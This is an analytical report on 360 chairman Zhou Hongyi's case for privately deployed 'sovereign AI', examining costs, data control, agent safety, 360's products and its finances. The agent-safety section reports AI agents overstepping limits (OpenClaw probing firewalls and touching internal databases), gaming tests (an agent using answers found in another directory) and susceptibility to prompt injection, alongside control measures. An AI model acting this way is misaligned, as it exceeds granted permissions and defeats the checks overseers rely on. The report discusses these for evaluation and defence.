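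A contract or a second supplier could remove much of the worry about price. A client can fix its price for several years, or choose an open-weight model that several cloud companies host and switch when one of them charges too much. Zhou himself says open models cost almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with suppliers keeping prices high for long.

A contract offers less protection against a shutdown, because it can't bind a government. When OpenAI blocked traffic from China in 2024, having a second supplier was more useful than any contract clause. A Chinese company that can choose among several Chinese clouds faces a modest risk of a shutdown. The risk looks larger from 360's position, because it is under American export controls.

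Owning the machines doesn't remove the risk either. Zhou said in June 2026, according to AGI-Signal, that some exported equipment contains a hidden interface that lets someone switch it off if it turns up in the wrong place. If he is right, a manufacturer may still be able to shut down a server that the client owns and keeps on its own premises.

Who keeps what the agents learn depends on how it is stored. Instructions, documents and records of past tasks are mostly text, and a client can move them to another supplier if the contract guarantees an export. But when a closed model is post-trained, the changed parameters stay with the supplier, and Zhou is right to worry about that. The client can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and copying its adapted parameters, even if the model runs on rented machines.

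According to the promotional article in 财经网, the knowledge, skills and task records that build up in 360's system belong to the client. The otherwise very similar report in 澎湃新闻 doesn't include that promise. Buyers of sovereign AI therefore also need a contract that confirms they own this material and requires it to be supplied in a format other software can read.

Contracts are weak protection because a client can rarely tell whether its supplier has kept the data or trained on them. Rules and standard terms help somewhat. In January 2025 China's industry ministry told data-centre operators to protect their clients' data better, as Qianxin noted, and the Beijing Lawyers Association's *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025) has chapters on model compliance, data security and service for government AI contracts. But a supplier faces no legal consequences for a breach that nobody discovers. With private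 deployment the supplier never receives the data, so fewer breaches can go undetected. This seems worth paying for when handling patient records, but hardly for drafting press releases.

### Separate or shared machines

The government's preference for shared systems also counts against a separate model for each office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) let provinces deploy models and computing power centrally and offer them over a government network. Prefectures follow the province's requirements, and counties should "in principle" not build their own. One stated reason is the security risk from "fragmentation", and the open servers described above suggest that this concern is reasonable.

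The guidelines do allow specialized models. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use products already on the market and on file with the regulator. For more specialized work, such as law enforcement or predicting market risks, they may train vertical models on expert knowledge and data. National ministries are to explore training such models for everyone in their field. Departments should also use computing power and models from the internet, as long as no secrets or sensitive information leak.

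Zhou could reply that a provincial system is a private deployment owned by the province. That is a good reply about data, since no outside company needs to see it, but a weaker one for the county, which now depends on the province much as Zhou's renter depends on the cloud. A county can still have its own agent on the shared model. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025) lists three ways to set one up: as a standard service on a software platform, through an interface in existing systems, or as a custom build.

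Cost is another reason to share machines. In a 2024 paper written with Alibaba, Deloitte put the utilization of computing resources at about 40% in public clouds and no more than 5% in private ones. If a machine costs 4 yuan an hour, an hour of useful work costs 10 yuan at 40% utilization and 80 yuan at 5%. The gap is plausible because an organization buys enough machines for its busiest hour and leaves them idle at night, while a cloud company can fill one client's quiet hours with another client's work.

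Alibaba sells public cloud, however, and the paper argues throughout for buying it. Its arithmetic is also hard to follow. The paper says these utilization rates reduce the American share of the world's computing power from 43% to 9.54% and the Chinese share from 26% to 5.12%. Applying the two rates to the paper's own split between public cloud and everything else gives 11.9% and 3.8%. The figures also cover computing in general, before agents were common, and an agent that processes the day's contracts overnight would raise a private machine's utilization considerably. We therefore rely more on the direction of the difference than on the factor of eight.

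Organizations can share machines without buying from Alibaba. The same paper reports that American federal programmes closed about 7,000 government data centres and raised the utilization of some servers from 5% to more than 65%. A province that pools its counties' demand could get part of that gain. The choice is harder for a single hospital. The Beijing commission found that hospitals often insist on keeping data in-house, but that buying and maintaining the machines is very expensive for them. Zhou expects inference chips to get cheaper, which would make idle machines less costly. Deloitte suggests a mix, with less critical work in the public cloud, and that suits most organizations better than fully private or fully public deployment.

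### From copilot to agent

Zhou's copilot rule of 2023 left every decision to a person, and the government guidelines of 2025 give models the same "supportive" role. The guidelines require visible warnings about a model's limits and, for services to the public, a review of its output, for example by a person or by comparing several models. This approach works well when someone reads a model's text before anything happens, but an agent may take fifty actions before anyone reads its output.

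By June 2026 Zhou was dividing agents into two kinds, according to AGI-Signal. A workflow agent follows a set procedure with tools the company has approved. An open-reasoning agent receives only a goal and decides how to reach it. Zhou considers open-reasoning agents more capable but unpredictable, like an employee who ignores the rules and has unlimited permissions. He also said they can use tens of times as many tokens as workflow agents, or even more than a hundred times as many.

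That ratio is possible, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a workflow has 10 steps and the model reads 2,000 tokens at each, or 20,000 in all. An open-reasoning agent takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to a history that the model rereads every time. It reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens,

about 128 times as many. The difference in cost is often smaller, because many suppliers charge less for text that the model has just processed. Zhou's examples are more extreme. He said that OpenClaw, an open-source agent known in China as the "lobster", could use ten million tokens to look up the weather. On the assumptions above that would take about 100 steps, which is a lot for a weather forecast, and he gave no measurements.

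360 spent six months trying to build a secure version of OpenClaw that would not delete files or damage machines. The company gave up, Zhou said, because nobody could predict what an open-reasoning agent would do next. He told 钛媒体 that OpenClaw was a toy a technical enthusiast had made for personal use. OpenClaw would download any software, use any permission and write any tool it lacked. He said it had probed firewalls and tried to operate databases on an internal network.

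The company then turned to the approach of Anthropic's Claude Code to build agents it could manage. This makes the distinction less clear than Zhou suggests, because Claude Code also receives a goal and works out its own steps. In its usual settings, though, it asks the user before it changes files or runs most commands. So 360 seems to have abandoned unlimited permission more than open reasoning.

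Zhou attributes agents' misbehavior to how their models are trained, so his explanation applies wherever the agents run. He told 钛媒体 that developers train models by rewarding success, which gives the models a tendency to reach their goals by any means. In 360's own tests, an agent that found the answers in another directory would use them to cheat. Zhou regards some loss of control as certain, though he doubts that the consequences would be very severe today. He pointed to recent incidents at American laboratories, where agents had pursued a score in ways that people had not imagined. Those laboratories own their models and have more control over them than any of his clients will.

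The remedies he recommends are sensible, and they apply equally to a cloud model:

- Isolation puts the agent in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. If the agent deletes something, it deletes a copy.
- A list of authorized tools limits what the agent can do. Ordinary software receives each request and refuses any that is not on the list.
- An audit record shows afterwards which tools the agent used and with what data.
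- Human approval holds back important actions, such as a payment, until a person agrees.

All four measures apply to the agent's actions, regardless of which machine holds the model's parameters. Zhou even suggested a cloud "office" as one place to isolate an agent, so that an accident would not reach the company's internal network. Private deployment without these measures may be the more dangerous option, since it can place an unpredictable program next to the company's databases.

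Private deployment also does not make a model harder to deceive. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Qianxin reported that DeepSeek failed 86% of prompt injection tests in early 2025. Newer models may do better, but downloading a model does not fix this weakness. A private operator also has to supply any filters that a cloud service would have included.

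Private deployment does have one advantage for control. A company that holds the model's parameters can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so the tests it ran before launch remain valid. Zhou objects to software whose functions change over a year without anyone telling the customer, and a cloud supplier can make such changes when it replaces a model. Some suppliers let clients stay on a fixed version, but usually only for a limited time.

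Human approval becomes difficult as the number of agents grows. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers, and people who approve requests all day soon stop reading them. Zhou proposes having other AI systems guard the agents and stop them when necessary. That may be unavoidable at this scale, but the guard systems can also make mistakes.

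He advises companies to introduce agents cautiously. They should train their staff first, then give them personal tools that are not connected to core production systems, and start on workflow agents only after three to six months. Yet he also told 钛媒体 that a company becomes truly "AI native" when AI completes a full cycle of the business without relying on people, which goes far beyond the copilot of 2023. A company that follows both pieces of advice has to decide in advance which actions still need a person, regardless of whether its model runs on its own premises or in the cloud.

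## What has 360 sold on this argument, and what is known of the results?

Since 2023, the company 360 has offered its own general model, specialized models for industries, security agents, a cloud workspace for office agents and a private system for "sovereign AI". Only some of these match what Zhou recommends to clients. The company's announcements include many figures about the products but hardly any about how customers benefited.

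### Zhinao and the eight building blocks

At the June 2023 launch of 360's own large model, Zhinao (智脑), Zhou said the company would build it into its search engine and security products, so its first user was 360 itself (Ma, *360 upped ante in AI large language model* (2023)). Zhinao is a general model with on the order of 100 billion parameters, according to a filing by 360's listed company, 三六零 (*2024年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案的年度评估报告* (2025)). Zhou had told enterprises in 2023 that very large models were too costly for them, though 360 can spread the cost over far more users than a single client can.

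360 also published open-weight Zhinao models with 7 billion parameters in April and November 2024, free for commercial use. On 360ZhiNao, its account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the company compares the November version with six other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhinao practically tied with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the Chinese tests, averaging 71.74 to Qwen2.5's 71.58. 360 ran the comparison itself, but it published overall results that put Zhinao third with 70.61, behind GLM-4 (73.11) and Qwen2.5 (71.78).

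These scores may help explain why 360 later left base models to others, since a client gained little by choosing Zhinao over a free model from Alibaba. 360 had itself adapted Meta's Llama 3 in May 2024. 360's sample script for post-training Zhinao is written for eight graphics cards, more than many of Zhou's intended clients would own, so they would need a supplier for that step.

At the World Intelligent Industry Expo in June 2024, Zhou said that building many specialized models took companies too much time and effort. He instead offered government bodies and enterprises eight ready-made building blocks that 360 had drawn from more than 100 trial projects, according to 新浪科技's *Governments and businesses embracing big data need to find the 'star scenes'* (2024). Each block contained several models, and a client would combine the blocks that suited its work and adapt them with a little further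 training.

Zhou's main example was an offshore oil engineering business in Tianjin, where he said the blocks had significantly improved several measures of production efficiency. He did not say which measures, or by how much. An engineering firm could easily measure the effect by recording how many hours its staff need to check a set of drawings before and after the change, and by having another department do the same work with a general model and the same documents. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the improvement came from the specialized models or from the reorganization that a new system requires.

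Zhou advised clients to look for "star" uses, where a model could cut staff or costs by a factor of ten. Few uses will qualify, and a tenfold cut in staff is hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2023 that AI should not lead to mass layoffs. For Tianjin, he proposed a plan with 100 companies, 100 uses and 100 specialized models. Ten months later, 360 reported that it had trained and delivered models in nearly 20 fields. It counted fields rather than customers, so we can't tell how far the plan progressed or whether clients kept using the models they bought.

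### Security agents and Tulongfeng

360's strongest claim to specialist knowledge is in security. The company says it holds alert data from 1.5 billion user devices and a library of more than 3 billion gigabytes of samples (三六零's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026)). Its customers are government bodies, large enterprises, operators of critical infrastructure and smaller firms, none of which could collect this much data on their own.

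360 sells customers a security model that it developed itself. In August 2025 it added a set of security agents and an AI-driven platform for running a company's security operations. China Daily (2025) described the focus as "security-as-a-service". Clients who buy security this way depend on an outside company. That is reasonable, since few organizations could manage their security alone, but it differs from the self-reliance that Zhou recommends for AI in general.

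In June 2026, 360 presented Tulongfeng (图龙锋), a system that searches for software flaws, as China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos. By then it had found 3,432 flaws, and the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, according to ThreatCluster's *China's Qihoo 360 Launches AI Models to Compete with US Cybersecurity Tools* (2026). 钛媒体 reported that the count was above 10,000 by October. Some of these flaws had been in Windows and Office for seven or eight years, and others were in agent programs such as Claude Code.

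The 105 confirmed flaws are about 3% of the June total. The rest may well be real, since official confirmation takes time. But a raw count mixes flaws that an attacker could exploit with harmless ones, and it doesn't show how many were false alarms. A buyer would learn more from the number that software makers had confirmed and fixed.

### Nano Work

Nano Work (纳米Work), which 360 launched on 28 July 2026, is a cloud workspace for company owners, one-person businesses and office employees. The user states a goal, and the platform assembles several AI "experts", chooses models and carries out the task. It can switch among the models of 16 suppliers and has three settings that trade cost against power, according to 钛媒体's *360发布新一代企业智能体工作平台纳米Work，首批用户每人赠1亿Token*.

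Nano Work is far from the private, specialized system that Zhou recommends, because its models come from many companies and its agents work in the cloud. When a user supplies only a goal, the product is also close to what Zhou calls an open-reasoning agent, which he considers unpredictable. According to 雷峰网's *发挥20年安全原生优势，360发布新一代企业智能体工作平台纳米Work*, 360 tries to contain the risk by isolating the agents in the cloud, limiting their permissions and protecting data. Isolation keeps an accident away from the client's own network, but the client controls neither the models nor the computing power. By the definition Zhou gave three months later, Nano Work is therefore closer to "rented" AI than to sovereign AI.

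Zhou recommends that companies train staff first, then introduce personal tools like this, and then workflow agents. He told 钛媒体 that the training should build a culture of trusting AI and turning to it first. Personal tools then let employees learn where mistakes do little harm. He had given a related reason in June, saying that a company's core knowledge lies more in its employees' experience and routines than in its manuals, so someone has to write it down before an agent can use it (ITBear's *周鸿祎谈企业AI落地* (2026)). Staff who already use agents are better placed to do that.

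The order makes sense, but during those first months employees may put into a cloud service the same files and working methods that Zhou argues sovereign AI should keep inside the company. A cautious firm could limit the trial to material it would not mind exposing.

360 tested the idea on itself before the launch. It used OpenClaw and other agents in more than 1,000 of its own business scenarios, collected over 56,000 pieces of feedback and went through 166 versions in five months, as 王 reported in *360闯入办公智能体赛道* (2026). These figures measure effort, and 360 did not report how many tasks the agents completed correctly or what each task cost. Changing versions about once a day also makes it harder for a client to rely on tests it ran the week before.

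At the launch, the owner of a breakfast shop in Kashgar said he had used Nano Work for marketing, shop design and legal questions while expanding from one shop to six. 雷峰网 calls the shop an internet favourite, so it had other reasons to grow. Nano Work had first appeared in public only a month before the launch, so it probably did not cause most of the expansion.

360 gave each early user 100 million free tokens and promised to help 1,000 small companies use AI. How long the tokens last depends on the kind of agent. A ten-step workflow that uses 20,000 tokens a run could run 5,000 times, while an open-ended task of fifty steps could run only about 39 times. According to ITBear, Zhou told reporters in June that he no longer expects the best models to become cheap. Clients who choose the strongest setting may therefore face substantial bills once their free tokens run out.

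### The sovereign AI system

The system that 360 announced in October 2026 fits Zhou's advice much better. It is for government bodies and enterprises, and the client can choose the model, post-train it and keep the data in its own network. 澎湃新闻 lists six parts:

- Software that manages computing power and assigns it to tasks.
- A "sovereign" large model.
- A knowledge base for the organization's own material.
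- An "agent factory", in which clients build agents.
- Agent Teams, a platform where people and agents work together.
- Security controls, which limit and record what agents do and leave key operations to a person.

360 says that some government and enterprise customers already use the system. In its announcement, the company named none of them and gave no price or measured result. It cited McKinsey's estimate that sovereignty requirements could affect 30% to 40% of the world's AI spending by 2030, a market of $500 billion to $600 billion. That estimate covers all the spending that such requirements might affect, so it is a poor guide to demand for 360's product.

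### A private key in the installer

In March 2026 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik found a private key in the installer of Security Claw (安全龙虾), 360's version of OpenClaw. A server uses its private key to prove its identity, so anyone who has the key and can redirect a user's traffic can pose as that server. The discovery was especially embarrassing because Zhou had promised at the launch that the product would "never leak passwords", as Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key* (2026) reported.

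DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine by matching it to its certificate, the public document that names the server. The certificate covered every address under myclaw.360.cn and was valid until April 2027. A replacement certificate with a new key appeared on 16 March, the day Olejnik's finding became public.

360 replied that it had packed the certificate into the installer by mistake and had since revoked it. According to gmt8press' *360 responded to the "Security lobster" private key leakage*, the company said that programs on the user's own computer used the certificate only to communicate with each other and that the data never reached the public internet. It therefore saw no substantial risk to accounts, passwords or devices. DomainTools, however, inferred that the assistant sends its requests to 360's cloud servers, in which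 case an attacker with the key might have read or altered them. It relied partly on the web address the program uses, but such an address can also point back to the user's own machine. DomainTools describes possible attacks but does not report that any took place.

The mistake also matters for private deployment, because software that runs on a client's own machines is still packaged by the supplier and can include the supplier's errors. A client of 360's private system should inspect each release before installing it, as with any supplier's software.

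### Revenue and rivals

360's accounts are better evidence than its launch events, though they cover the whole company. In 2025 it had revenue of 8.69 billion yuan, up 9.4%, and a net profit of 263 million yuan, after a loss of 1.09 billion the year before. It spent 3.23 billion yuan, or 37% of revenue, on research and development, according to Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). That is a heavy investment, but it includes research outside AI.

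王 (2026), in *费用下降叠加投资收益增长，360上半年扣非净利1.53亿元*, breaks down the revenue for the first half of 2026. These figures are unaudited, as 三六零 (2026) notes.

| Business | Revenue, million yuan | Change on a year earlier | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet advertising and services | 2,075 | about −1% | 50% |
| Internet value-added services | 1,226 | +35.4% | 29% |
| Smart hardware | 347 | about −1.5% | 8% |
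| Security | 310 | +22.3% | 7% |

360's security business grew quickly, but the company still earns nearly seven times as much from advertising. It says its security model is in use in government, finance, energy, manufacturing and transport. It did not disclose the value of orders from these sectors or its revenue from AI products.

The fast-growing value-added business includes subscriptions to AI tools, but also games such as the Chinese versions of *World of Tanks* and *World of Warships*. A broker's report quoted in 中财网's *三六零盈利反转叠加AI Agent放量 增长逻辑重估* (2026) attributes most of the growth to agent products, including Nano Work. Nano Work can't have contributed much, because 360 launched it four weeks after the half-year ended.

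Net profit for the half-year was 216 million yuan, and 180 million of investment income came from 360's 30% stake in a Tianjin bank. In the third quarter, revenue fell by 3.9% and net profit by 32%, which the company attributed to lower investment income (三六零's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026)). That was Nano Work's first quarter on sale, but two months is too little time to judge a product that started with a free allowance. So far, the accounts don't show whether Zhou's argument is good business.

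360 faces strong competition. The research firm Analysys counted more than 60 million visits to 17 Chinese office-agent platforms in June 2026, according to 王. Tencent's WorkBuddy had the most, with 20.97 million, about a third of the total. The count does not measure sales and predates Nano Work's launch. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance each develop their own models, and each is combining its AI office products. 360 has to persuade clients that its security and its choice of suppliers are worth more than a package from one of these companies.

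### The commercial interest

Zhou benefits directly if 360 does well. He owns 5.35% of the company and votes its largest shareholder's 47.10%, according to 三六零, so he controls just over half the votes. In August 2026 he told employees that 360 was restarting its business with AI. Every manager must deliver at least one AI product or business innovation, and the result counts in the annual review (DoNews' *周鸿祎发布全员信* (2026)).

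Zhou's advice suits 360's business. Clients who worry about leaks and uncontrolled agents have reason to buy security products. Private deployment replaces a subscription with a project that needs installation, adaptation and support, all of which 360 can sell. And if base models are free and interchangeable, the valuable part of the market is agent platforms and AI security, where 360 competes. Alibaba and Tencent advise the opposite, which suits their interest in selling cloud services.

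Zhou's advice has also changed with what 360 sells. He recommended small specialized models while the company was offering its building blocks, then agents as it launched its own, and sovereign AI when it had a system of that name. The timing doesn't show whether he recommends what 360 has to sell or 360 builds what he believes in, because the whole industry moved from models to agents in the same years.

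None of this makes the argument false, and readers can check much of the reasoning without trusting Zhou, such as the point that a private model keeps data from the supplier. His commercial interest matters more for claims that only 360 can check, such as the improvement in Tianjin or the use of the sovereign AI system. A company chooses which trials to talk about and has little reason to present disappointing ones at a launch. Before paying for a private system, a client should therefore speak to existing customers, ask for results measured before and after deployment, and run its own comparison with a general model.

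Some of Zhou's statements are more credible because they are awkward for 360. He predicted that model makers would wipe out traditional security vendors, conceded that Tulongfeng trails American systems, and admitted that his engineers could not make OpenClaw safe. These admissions still have some commercial use, since a client who believes that open agents are unsafe is more likely to pay for 360's controls.
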